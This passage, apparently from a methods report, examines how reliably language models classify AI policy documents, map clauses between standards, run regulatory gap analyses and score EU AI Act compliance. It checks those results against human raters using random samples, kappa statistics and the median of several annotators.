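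| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |

If the model wrongly credited seven of the 267 documents, and the other counts are correct, governance failure drops from second place to third. Its lead in the last column is larger, but 37 wrong ratings out of 107 would move it from first to fourth. Hung and colleagues also describe it as the only widely mentioned risk that documents often treat in depth, with good coverage in 40% of the documents that mention it. The rule that a document must address the risk itself may have removed many false credits, but neither the dashboard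 nor the paper gives an error rate for the category.

The paper's broad contrast between frequently and rarely mentioned risks is much less likely to be the result of model error. The model found security risks in 332 documents and environmental harm in 38. To close that gap, it would have to have wrongly credited almost nine in ten of those 332 documents with mentioning security risks, unless it also missed many mentions of environmental harm.

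Different errors affect other findings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* reports that documents mention risks most often at the "deploy" and "operate and monitor" stages. According to learnbydoingwithsteven, the model tends to confuse those two stages and to apply stages too widely. A single clause on monitoring may therefore count towards both.

The model is more likely to miss a sector than to add one wrongly, because it relies on a document naming the sector explicitly. Hung and colleagues conclude that finance receives little attention relative to how vulnerable experts think it is. If the model overlooked bills that refer to lenders or credit scores without mentioning the financial sector, the real gap would be smaller than the one they report.

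Even perfect labels would not show which risks the law covers most. Among the documents that the April update classed as binding in form, 44% were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals. Hung and colleagues count enacted and proposed documents alike and give a narrow bill as much weight as a major executive order. They fairly describe the result as a measure of "documentary attention".

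### Spot checks and random samples

The project uses spot checks to find misclassifications and improve the tool. In a spot check, someone opens a few documents, often because a score looks odd or because they know the text. This takes little effort and shows what kinds of mistakes a model makes. A few examples are enough to expose a confusion such as the one over governance failure.

A spot check could also clear up an oddity in Hung and colleagues' appendix, where a table prints the definition of fraud under the heading for weapons and cyberattacks, and vice versa. This may be only a slip in the table. But if the model's instructions had the same swap, the counts for the two risks would be swapped too. One of the paper's examples of a gap, that only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, would then actually describe documents on weapons and cyberattacks. Reading a handful of documents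 from each category would show whether the labels were swapped.

Spot checks can't show how common a mistake is, because the checker's reasons for opening a document affect what she finds. If she opens documents with surprising scores, she will find a higher error rate than in the collection as a whole. She has little reason to open a document with a plausible score of 1, so she will miss most omissions.

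In a random sample, every document has a known chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample estimates the rate in the collection. If experts found 10 errors in 100 randomly chosen documents, the rate in a large collection would probably be between about 5% and 18%. Once the team has changed its prompts to fix those errors, it needs a new sample, because the prompts have been adjusted to fit the old one.

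The sample should also come from the documents behind the claim being tested. To test whether governance failure leads in good coverage, experts could read a random 50 of the 107 documents that the model rated 3, without seeing any scores. If they confirmed 40, between about 77 and 94 of the 107 would deserve the rating, and the category would keep its lead over security, at 73. If they confirmed 25, the range would be about 43 to 64, and the category would fall behind security, transparency and robustness. Both calculations assume that the other categories' counts are correct and leave out documents that the model missed. Experts could estimate how many it missed from a second sample of documents it scored lower, and statistical methods can combine the two samples into corrected totals.

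In a smaller project by the same research group, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a model coded which of the 24 risks each of 200 large companies acknowledges in its public documents. People were able to review all 4,800 classifications, and a keyword search had already narrowed the documents to matching passages. The AGORA map has more than 24,000 risk scores, and each depends on how fully a whole document covers the risk, so checking a random sample is more realistic there.

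In November 2026, the map's project page still described a systematic validation study as "ongoing". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's list of reports and methods didn't include such a study as of August 2026, and Hung and colleagues leave more extensive validation to future work.

### A UK tool checked on 604 documents

The UK Department for Business and Trade tested a similar tool on far more documents and published the results for each field. More than 100 British regulators issue guidance in different formats, and the department wants to put about 30,000 documents into one searchable database. For that it needs metadata, such as each document's type, date and intended audience. The department's *Regulatory Language Processor* (2026) describes how a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 produced this metadata. The work began in 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but the checking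 method still applies.

Two contractors tagged 604 documents without seeing the model's tags or each other's. An archivist from the National Archives then marked all three sets of tags as correct or incorrect. This design avoids the weakness of the Consult evaluations, in which the human baseline came from people who had started from the tool's answers. The model also judged the tags, as a test of whether it could pick out doubtful ones for people to review. The table shows the percentage marked correct in each field.

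| Field | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Model | Model, by its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | 99 | 91 | 45 | 95 |
| Document type | 100 | 100 | 35 | 99 |
| Date valid | 73 | 20 | 74 | 96 |
| Regulatory topics | 86 | 21 | 82 | 89 |
| Description | 58 | 92 | 95 | 94 |
| Geographical coverage | 99 | 100 | 85 | 98 |
| Sector | 99 | 87 | 96 | 98 |
| Status | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the eight fields | 89.3 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 96.1 |

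On average, the model did as well as the second contractor, a business analyst with no background in regulation. But the contractor got most dates and topics wrong, while the model got most audiences and document types wrong. An overall score would have hidden both problems, and the model's good descriptions don't help a business that filters the database by document type.

The two failures have different causes. For the audience tags, the archivist wanted more detail than the model gave. The model tagged rules on oil storage with "businesses", which the archivist marked wrong, while the first contractor's "Companies storing oil" was right. The department argues that looser tags can still be usable in a search, although "businesses" would do little to narrow the results.

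The instructions for document type hadn't told the model to choose from guidance, standards or codes of conduct. After the department added the list, 70% of the classifications in a checked sample were correct, double the earlier score but still well below the contractors' 100%.

The department concludes that the model is about as accurate as a person, partly because a statistical test that compared the taggers in pairs found no significant differences. But the test results don't match the scores. For document type, the results show no difference between the first contractor and the model, although their scores differ by 65 percentage points and the test's threshold for significance is about five. For audience, the results show a difference of two points instead of 54. The model was clearly worse than both people on these two fields.

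The model approved 95% of its own audience tags and 99% of its own document types, so relying on its judgement would have hidden both failures. The department accepts that this kind of check can't replace random sampling and recommends using a different model to do it.

It plans to have people check a random sample from every batch, around 400 documents for a batch of 30,000. At the contractors' pace of just over five minutes per document, tagging 400 from scratch would take one person about five working days. Each document supplies one tag per field, so the clustering that weakens a test on six documents matters much less here. The sample would estimate the accuracy of any field to within about five percentage points. It would be less useful for finding a problem with one regulator's documents, because there are more than 100 regulators and the sample would contain about four documents from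 each on average, with fewer from the small ones.

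## Crosswalks and gap analyses between standards

A crosswalk is a table that matches provisions of one standard or policy to corresponding provisions of another. Companies use crosswalks to estimate how much of a new standard they already meet. In a gap analysis, a company compares its security or safety measures with a standard and lists the clauses it doesn't yet satisfy. Mistakes in a crosswalk or gap analysis can have legal consequences because compliance with a standard sometimes counts as compliance with a related law, as Imperial, Jones and Tayyar Madabushi explain in *Standardizing Intelligence* (2025).

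Researchers have begun to test models on both tasks. The models' findings are harder to check than the risk scores in the governance map, because a reviewer has to read two texts and decide how they relate. The tests so far are small, and their headline figures for expert agreement overstate how much the experts confirmed.

### What one line of a crosswalk asserts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes crosswalks between its own security guidance and other standards. Its guide for people who write them, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), points out that a plain crosswalk indicates only that two provisions are related. They might be equivalent, one might be a prerequisite for the other, or they might overlap, so the user still has to read both.

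NIST also offers a more exact mapping style with five relationship types from set theory. Suppose clause A of one standard reads, "The operator shall record security incidents and review the records every year." How it relates to clause B of another standard depends on B's wording.

| Clause B | A's relationship to B | What a firm that meets A must still do to meet B |
|---|---|---|
| "The operator shall log security incidents and examine the log annually." | Equal | Nothing |
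| "The operator shall record security incidents." | Superset of | Nothing |
| "The operator shall record security incidents, review the records every year and send each review to the regulator." | Subset of | Send the reviews |
| "The operator shall record security incidents and report serious ones to the regulator." | Intersects with | Report serious incidents |
| "The operator shall train new staff in fire safety." | No relationship | Train new staff |

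The word "similar" would fit the first four rows, but it doesn't show that complying with one standard can satisfy another without the reverse being true. The "superset" and "subset" rows could receive the same similarity score, although the firm has nothing left to do in one case and is in breach in the other. "Superset" is also easier to check than a similarity score, because a reviewer can refute it by finding one duty in B that A lacks, while no single passage refutes a score of 3 out of 5.

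Scarfone and colleagues also want the expert to state whether a relationship concerns the wording, the meaning or the practical result. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework have almost identical provisions on issuing and revoking credentials, but the first refers to "users" and the second to "individuals". The provisions intersect in wording. They are equal in meaning if both documents use the terms for the same people, but if users are only some of the individuals, the first provision is a subset of the second. NIST recorded them as equal in meaning.

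None of the five types covers conflict. If A required firms to keep records for five years and B required them to delete the same records after three, labeling the pair "intersects with" would hide the conflict. Another style in NIST's guide, which describes how one provision helps to achieve another, does include the type "contrary".

NIST also recommends recording only the strongest direct relationships in most cases. A missing line therefore doesn't prove that two provisions are unrelated, and a reviewer can't count omissions unless the crosswalk's developers stated how complete they meant it to be.

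### Five models compare ten policy documents

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, Japan AI Safety Institute, April 2026) tested how much a crosswalk depends on the model that writes it, using ten public documents on AI policy. ChatGPT-5.2 first extracted the activities described in each document and assigned each activity to one of 15 fixed categories, such as data quality, transparency or international cooperation. These lists stayed the same for the rest of the experiment.

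Five other models worked from the lists: Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next 80B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Nano 3 30B. For each category, each model summarised both documents in a pair, described how they differed and scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Each model made 135 comparisons across nine pairs, all of which included the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute.

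The models' average scores were high for safety science and international cooperation and low for content authentication, which covers techniques such as watermarking. Scores also varied widely between models for content authentication and for several categories in the annual review of a Canadian research programme. Qwen3's scores were comparatively far from Gemma 3's, and Nemotron's tended to differ from those of the other models.

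In this scheme, a score of 0 can mean either that the documents describe mostly different activities or that one of them has no activity in that category. A policymaker looking for conflicts between two countries would need to know which.

Three AI safety researchers then scored two of the nine pairs: the UK agenda with the 2023 US executive order on AI, and the UK agenda with the 2025 US action plan. Semitsu and colleagues describe the researchers' agreement as high and print every score, so readers can calculate the usual measures of agreement.

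| | UK agenda and US executive order | UK agenda and US action plan | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between two experts, in points | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Categories where all three gave the same score | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 8 of 30 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

An alpha of 0.65 is just below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires even for tentative conclusions. The three experts scored security in the second pair 0, 2 and 3. They also had the extracted activities, the summaries and the comparison in front of them, which probably raised their agreement.

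The models' scores differed from the experts' by 1 to 2 points on average, compared with 0.78 between two experts. For each expert, the average difference was 0.43 to 0.70 points larger for the most distant model than for the closest. For each model, the average difference varied by only about 0.3 points across experts, so Semitsu and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of expert. But the 0.3 understates how much the experts differ, because two experts can be equally far from a model in opposite directions.

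At best, a model's scores were slightly closer to the experts' than those of a program that gave every category a 2 without reading anything. That program would have been 1.1 points from the experts on average. Knowing that 2 is the best constant takes hindsight, but a constant 3 would have been almost as close, at 1.2 points.

Semitsu and colleagues plausibly attribute the distance partly to their prompts, which gave the models no worked examples or detailed scoring rules. A model that scored every category a point and a half too high would still rank the categories correctly, and rank correlation can distinguish this from random error, while average distance can't. *PASTA* (2026), which tests a tool for scoring compliance with several AI policies, reports rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.76 with the consensus of three experts. It also reports scores within one point of the consensus in 87%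 to 94% of cases, but that is an easier test than it sounds. In the Japanese study, a score of 2 every time would have been within one point of the experts' median in 23 of 30 comparisons.

### What two pairs can validate

The expert check shows that none of the five models could replace the experts on these two pairs. A stronger model might have come closer, since none of the five was among the strongest available in April 2026 and two had only about 30 billion parameters.

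The check doesn't support conclusions about the other seven pairs. Both checked pairs combine the same UK document with a White House document, and neither includes the Canadian review on which the models disagreed so much. Agreement among the experts fell sharply from the first pair to the second, so it could be different again on a third. If the correlation is 0.2, as assumed earlier for the six-document pilot, the 30 comparisons also provide only about as much information as eight independent ones.

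Checking more pairs of the same kind would not test the first step, because the experts received activities that ChatGPT-5.2 had already extracted and sorted. If it overlooked a passage, that passage was missing from the lists used by both the five models and the experts. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote, which would reduce the differences in scoring but wouldn't recover the missing passage.

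One of their examples shows how an early decision can distort the comparison. ChatGPT-5.2 placed the UK institute's statement that it had hired technical experts under "Human Capital Investment and Education". The statement fits the category's title but not its description, which is about digital literacy and education. A model could then compare recruitment with a plan to teach AI skills.

### A gap analysis with and without the source text

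In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis*, Mariyanayagam (2026) tested what happens when a model has to work from memory. The test used 93 information-security risks from Stratsys, a company that sells compliance software. For each risk, the model had to find the relevant clause in both ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, and guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, on meeting the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive. The model then judged whether the company's existing measures covered the clause and, if not, recommended improvements.

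Each model chose clauses once from memory and once with retrieval, where a search system found the five most relevant clauses and the model picked one. The table shows how often each model chose the same clause as an expert at Stratsys.

| | GPT-5.1, from memory | GPT-5.1, with retrieval | Claude Opus 4.6, from memory | Claude Opus 4.6, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27002 | 43.0% | 79.6% | 86.0% | 84.9% |
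| ENISA guidance | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 35.5% |

Retrieval nearly doubled GPT-5.1's accuracy on the ISO document but barely changed Claude's, which fell by one risk out of 93. Neither model identified any ENISA clause from memory. ENISA published the guidance in June 2025, and Mariyanayagam infers that it was missing from both models' training data.

Even with retrieval, the models chose the wrong ENISA clause for about two-thirds of the risks. The search included the right clause in its five results for only 59 of the 93 risks, and GPT-5.1 picked it for 31 of those. So 34 of GPT-5.1's 62 errors came from the search and 28 from the model's choice, and replacing only the model could fix at most those 28.

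Retrieval also helps reviewers check the model's choices, even when the model remembers the standard well. In the retrieval runs, the model had to quote the words in the clause that supported its choice, and a reviewer can check that quotation against the text.

The thesis also reports that GPT-5.1 with retrieval judged coverage correctly for 98.9% of risks under a "relaxed" rule. The published counts fit a rule that treats "partially covered" and "covered" as the same answer. A third of the risks had no existing measures written down, and "not covered" was the correct answer for only those risks. A script that checked whether the existing-measures field was blank would therefore have scored 100% under this rule.

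Under the strict rule, GPT-5.1 with retrieval was 65.6% accurate. It never answered "covered", although the measures for 31 of the 93 risks were complete. Mariyanayagam considers this a cautious error, since overlooking a gap may do more harm than reporting one that doesn't exist. Still, a company relying on this output would get a list of 93 gaps, and a third of them would be false.

### What the model judge and the expert tested

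Mariyanayagam had Claude Opus 4.6 judge GPT-5.1's recommendations with and without retrieval. Claude chose the version with retrieval in 80.7% of 83 pairs and the version without it in 16.9%. A security professional who rated a sample of recommendations for the ISO document gave the two versions nearly equal average scores, 4.55 and 4.45 out of 5.

These results are compatible. The judge compared two versions directly, so it could consistently pick one even if it was only slightly better. The professional rated each recommendation separately and gave most of them the top mark, which left little room for a difference. The versions with retrieval were also longer, averaging 395 words compared with 342, and a judge biased towards long answers would pick them for that reason alone.

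The same professional marked whether the clause choices in a sample of 120 outputs matched the reference answers, and agreed with the automatic scoring on all 120 for the ISO document (kappa 1.00). For ENISA the kappa was 0.97. This agreement confirms that the software compared clause numbers correctly. Mariyanayagam also interprets it as indirect agreement between the Stratsys expert who chose the reference answers and the professional who checked the outputs, but it does not show whether the reference answers were right.

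Experts who make such choices independently rarely agree this well. The transport department's two researchers, for example, reached a kappa of 0.77. To test the Chalmers reference, a second expert would have to choose clauses for a sample of the risks without seeing the first expert's answers. Until then, the 86.0% and 79.6% measure agreement with one person, who also supplied the risks.

### Errors specific to standards

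Standards share a small set of words such as "risk", "control" and "record", so a model can match two clauses that use the same terms but impose different duties. The clearest documented case is the confusion over governance failure in the MIT governance map. GPT-5.1 may have made a related mistake in the Chalmers experiment. Working from memory, it chose the correct family but a different control within it for 39.8% of the risks. Similar wording within a family could explain this, but the thesis doesn't test the cause.

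In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A model that ignores the difference could report two clauses as equivalent when only one is binding. Neither the Japanese study nor the Chalmers thesis measured how often this happens. The models in the Japanese study also worked in Japanese, so the distinction could disappear in translation. People can blur the distinction too. Mariyanayagam describes the clauses of ISO/IEC 27002 and the ENISA document as requirements against which organisations are assessed, although both documents are guidance.

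The meaning of a clause also depends on definitions and scope, as with NIST's "users" and "individuals". ISO/IEC 27002 sets out its scope and definitions in the first four chapters, while the search index in the Chalmers experiment contained the controls, which begin in chapter 5. The prompt told the model to use only the text it had been given. This prevents invented clause numbers, but it also meant the model had to interpret each control without the standard's definitions.

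It is easy to use a superseded edition without noticing. NIST's provision on credentials was PR.AC-1 in version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework and is PR.AA-01 in version 2.0, so a model that relies on the older edition would cite a number that no longer exists. Policy documents can also be revoked. Half of the expert check in the Japanese study concerned the 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation doesn't matter for a test of the method, but a reader who used the results to compare current policies would be misled.

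ISO sells its standards, so many users ask a model about a standard without having the text to give it. In the Chalmers test, GPT-5.1 found the right ISO clause for 43.0% of the risks without the text and 79.6% with it. Claude scored 86.0% from memory, but a model can identify the right control from its number and title, which many public documents repeat. Judging whether a company satisfies the control requires the full wording. The licence also prevented Mariyanayagam from publishing the search index, so other researchers can't repeat the retrieval test without buying the standard.

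### What ISO and IEC allow

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many standards jointly, have relaxed their rules on the use of AI by the committees that write standards. Earlier ISO guidance banned AI-generated text and images from all ISO content, while IEC (2025) made an exception for tools it provided. Version 2.0 of their *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, released in 2026, extends the exception to tools provided by either organisation or by one of their national members.

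How committee members may use an AI tool now depends on who supplied it. They may edit or translate a draft standard with a tool licensed by ISO or IEC. For tools licensed by a national member, the answer is "maybe", because many are still in pilots. Committee members may use tools they obtained themselves for brainstorming and research, and for emails that contain nothing confidential, but not for drafts. The guidance also forbids them to let AI take part or make decisions in their place.

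The listed uses don't include crosswalks or gap analyses, though the list is only illustrative. The rule for personal tools is clear: "No use or creation of ISO and IEC content is permitted." A committee member therefore may not paste two published standards into a personal chatbot account and ask for a crosswalk. If the member asks without pasting the text, the answer comes from the model's memory and may contain errors.

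The guidance tells members to verify a model's output but doesn't specify a method, such as a blind check or a minimum sample, and it gives no accuracy figures from the pilots. More details may come from events such as the July 2026 summit announced in *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The summit included a session on how standards bodies use AI.

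NIST's guide to mapping is more specific, although it assumes that people do the mapping. Scarfone and colleagues advise experts to write down the reason for each relationship and to have others review a representative sample before they map the rest. The same steps would suit a model's crosswalk. A reviewer could check each line more directly if it named one of the five relationship types and quoted the supporting words from both clauses, instead of giving a score such as 3 out of 5.

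## Compliance judgements on which lawyers disagree

Compliance with a law is harder to check than a match between two clauses, because qualified lawyers can reach different answers from the same file and the same article. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. The legal annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and nine of the ten models agreed more closely with the annotators' combined score than the annotators did with one another. Part of that difference comes from combining the scores, and the interpretation of the rest depends on why the annotators disagreed.

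### Files with a planted breach

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring or recruitment, must assess compliance before putting a system on the market. By some estimates this takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500 per system. Providers rarely publish the technical documentation behind these assessments, and hiring experts to write new examples would have been too expensive. The researchers therefore had gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 120 excerpts of such documentation.

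The model first described fictional AI systems for eight high-risk uses. It then drew up a "compliance profile" from one description and one article of the Act, setting out whether and how the system should breach the article. Finally, it wrote documentation to fit the profile without saying whether the system complied. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

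Each excerpt addresses Article 9 (risk management), 10 (data governance), 12 (record-keeping), 14 (human oversight) or 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). In one Article 10 example, a fictional system called SafeRoute Traffic Monitor predicts road hazards from data that come mostly from affluent central districts. Outlying areas have about 35% of the road network but supply less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimates the risk there. The provider has recalibrated the model, which only partly fixes the problem, and warns users about the rest.

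### Six annotators and a five-point scale

Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and one law student rated the excerpts. Only two of the six named AI regulation as their specialism, because few people know the Act well and have time for long annotation work. The raters attended a training session on the relevant articles and were told to study the Act for an hour before starting. They could consult legal commentaries but not language models, and the researchers expected them to spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt.

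Three annotators independently scored each excerpt from 1, "very low probability of compliance", to 5, "very high probability", and justified the score in a few sentences. They didn't see the compliance profile. The instructions warned them not to choose 3 simply because they were unsure.

Krippendorff's alpha for the 360 scores was 0.651. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and lower than expected for less subjective tasks. They point out that no court had yet interpreted the Act and that its technical standards were still in preparation. The figure is also just below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions. If the calculation used squared distances, which is usual for numerical scores, two annotators' scores were typically about 1.2 points apart.

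The annotators also often disagreed with the intended compliance of the excerpts. They gave 154 scores of 4 or 5. The 40 excerpts steered towards compliance could have received at most 120 of these, so at least 34 went to excerpts that were meant to contain a breach. The model may not have written the breach into the text, the annotators may have missed it, or they may have seen it and considered it lawful. The researchers therefore had good reason not to treat the profiles as the correct answers.

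### What a real file would add

The annotators found most of the excerpts believable, and 276 of their 360 plausibility scores were 4 or 5. But little real documentation is public, so they probably had few examples to compare the excerpts with.

The excerpts are also easier to assess than real files in one important respect. The researchers told the model to include everything an assessor would need, and not to create breaches that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation. For example, SafeRoute's provider discloses the percentages that show its data are skewed. A real provider might leave them out, and an assessor would have to notice the gap and ask for them. Six compliance professionals told the researchers that real assessments often involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators.

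A real file also covers many articles, so an assessor may have to compare a claim in one document with a test result in another to find a breach. The scores measure how well models judge a short, candid account of one issue, and probably overstate how well the models would handle a complete file.

In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) used real open-source systems to compare AI tools' assessments with legal experts' opinions, and found only partial alignment. Their tools looked for gaps in existing documentation, which is a different task, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much harder real files are.

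### How the models compared with the median

Ten models received the same excerpts and articles as the annotators, but couldn't look anything up. The researchers measured each model's agreement with the median of the three human scores, using a kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the scores. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current models. The table shows six of the ten.

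| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Scored above the median | Scored below the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators' median score exactly on 72 of the 120 excerpts and was more than one point away on only seven. When it was wrong, it was usually too strict. Almost all of o3 mini's errors were too lenient, so a company relying on it would often have received a more favourable compliance rating than the annotators would have given. On average, five of the ten models gave scores above the median and five gave scores below it.

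GPT-4o ranked the excerpts about as well as GPT-5 did, but its scores were too high, which lowered its kappa. Asking it to be harsh cut its average excess from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, because the harsher scores followed the annotators' order less closely. Withholding the text of the article lowered kappa more, to 0.654.

### Why a median is easier to match than a lawyer

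A median removes many individual errors, as the crowd workers' majority vote did in the transport department's evaluation. A model can therefore agree with the median more closely than the experts agree with each other. In the invented scores below, each lawyer differs from the common view by one point on two of the six excerpts, and so does the model.

| Excerpt | Lawyer A | Lawyer B | Lawyer C | Median | Model |
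|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The model matches the lawyers' median score on four excerpts, and so does each lawyer. Any two lawyers give the same score on only two excerpts, because they disagree wherever either one departs from the median. The model matches each individual lawyer on only two or three.

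In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model scored 168 images, and the model agreed with the majority label more closely than any two people agreed with each other. Its weighted kappa was 0.73 with the majority label and between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of scoring scientific figures, found a similar gap. The best model was within one point of the average human score 93.4% of the time, while pairs of people were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. *SciFigQual-Bench* warns that these are different quantities and that the comparison doesn't show superhuman performance.

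For scores on a numerical scale, the Spearman–Brown formula shows how much combining helps. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a single-annotator reliability (r) of 0.65, the average of three annotators has a reliability of about 0.85. This gain depends on the annotators' errors being independent. All six AIReg-Bench annotators attended the same training session, so a mistaken interpretation they picked up there would remain in the median.

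A rough calculation suggests that taking the median of three annotators' scores explains only part of the best models' lead. It assumes that each annotator's score is a shared judgement plus an independent personal deviation, and that agreement between two annotators is 0.65. Under these assumptions, another annotator would have a weighted kappa of about 0.72 with the median, and a model that reproduced the shared judgement perfectly would reach about 0.89. Of the ten models, five scored 0.77 or more, three scored 0.72 or 0.73 (about the same as another annotator would), and two scored below 0.70.

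The best models were therefore probably closer to the group's view than another annotator would have been. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were also the only models that passed a statistical test for replacing any of the human annotators. But if the group is wrong about the law, a model that is close to its view is wrong too.

### Three reasons for disagreement

Careless errors, vague instructions and real disputes about the law can all lead two annotators to the same conflicting scores. The three annotators who assessed SafeRoute scored its compliance 2, 3 and 3, and their written reasons show signs of all three causes.

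One annotator wrote that warnings to users were the only measure in effect, but seems to have overlooked the sentence in the excerpt saying that the provider had also recalibrated its model. This is a careless error, because rereading the text is enough to settle the point.

The same annotator concluded that the system "does not fully comply" and chose 3, for a moderate probability of compliance. That score makes sense only if the scale measures how far the system complies, because someone confident that a system falls short should give compliance a lower probability. The annotator who chose 2 decided against 1 because Article 10 contains few clear-cut requirements, which made it hard to tell what should count as a 1. Two annotators could share the same view of SafeRoute and still give different scores, because the instructions don't say how to score partial compliance.

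Clearer instructions also can't settle the legal question of whether SafeRoute's data meets Article 10, which requires data to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The provider documented the gap in its data, corrected part of it, warned users and limited the intended use to central areas. The annotator who chose 2 thought the provider's justifications were mostly unreasonable, but another lawyer might accept the narrower purpose as a solution. They could disagree even if both had read every sentence correctly and understood the scale in the same way.

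To find out why two annotators disagree, a project can save their original scores and then show each of them the other's reasons and the passages they rely on. If one of them withdraws a claim about the text, the disagreement came from an error. If they hold the same view but used the scale differently, the instructions caused the disagreement. If they agree on the facts and the scale but still reach different conclusions, they disagree about the law.

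A first version of this analysis could use AIReg-Bench's written justifications and would need no new annotation. The annotators could also mark an excerpt as difficult to assess, but few did, so the marks are little help in finding the disputes.

### What an adjudicator can settle

Adjudication, in which another expert decides between conflicting scores, is the right way to remove careless errors because the adjudicator can point to the answer in the document.

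When annotators disagree because an instruction is vague, the project has to rewrite the instruction and rescore every item it affects, including those on which the annotators happened to agree. A ruling on the disputed item alone would leave the next annotator with the same uncertainty.

An adjudicator can't end a real legal dispute, because her ruling is one more opinion, however senior she is. If a regulator needs a single position so that it treats similar companies alike, it should record the ruling as its own interpretation of the law and keep the original scores so that others can see the question was open.

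A median score can hide disagreement among lawyers. If three lawyers score an excerpt 1, 5 and 5, the median is 5. A model that scores it 1, for the same reasons as the first lawyer, is then counted as four points wrong.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends leaving disputed items unresolved and reporting a range. Suppose lawyers agree that 50 of 120 files comply and that 55 don't, but can't settle the other 15. The share that complies is then between 42% and 54%, depending on how one counts the disputed files. When disputes are common, the range becomes too wide to be useful as an estimate, but it still shows a ministry how often the lawyers disagree, which a single percentage would hide.

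### Two people with almost no common reading

Combining and adjudicating both assume that raters understand the question in mostly the same way. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, August 2026) shows what happens when they don't. It tests systems that propose research questions in astronomy. Raters see each proposed question alongside abstracts of later papers and decide whether researchers went on to answer it, partly address it, pose it without resolving it, or ignore it.

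Two human raters, a professional annotation team and a non-expert, independently labelled 90 questions. The non-expert had created one of the sets of questions under test but didn't know which system each question came from. The raters gave the same label less than half the time. Their kappa was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.32, so agreement is low even at the upper end of the interval.

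Five models had kappas of 0.17 to 0.26 with the professional team. These scores don't show that the models were as good as a human rater, because the team and the other person had a kappa of only 0.17 with each other. A low kappa with either one is therefore little evidence of a model's accuracy. By the Spearman–Brown formula, about 20 raters who agree this poorly would be needed for their average to reach a reliability of 0.8, and that average would blend different understandings of the labels.

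The two most advanced models, from different companies, agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.60. A developer who checked one model only against the other would have seen a kappa more than three times the human figure. Mao treats this as a warning against using agreement between models as evidence of reliability.

He blames the labels, which don't specify how much progress counts as answering a question. One of his experiments with a model supports this. When the model repeated the task with identical instructions, its labels matched its earlier ones with a kappa above 0.9. When he replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept every definition word for word, the kappa fell to 0.57. The model had been relying partly on the names themselves, such as "answered", and people may do the same. Renaming the categories is an easy way to test whether the written definitions determine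 the answers.

The raters' backgrounds may explain some of the disagreement too. The non-expert chose "not addressed" for nine questions, compared with 24 for the professional team. Mao suggests that this was partly because they differed in how sceptical they were that later research had substantially resolved a question. Adding a second professional team would show how much disagreement remains when both raters have relevant training. Mao proposes fewer labels, criteria that raters can check one by one, and a minimum level of human agreement before anyone scores a model.

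### How written rules develop

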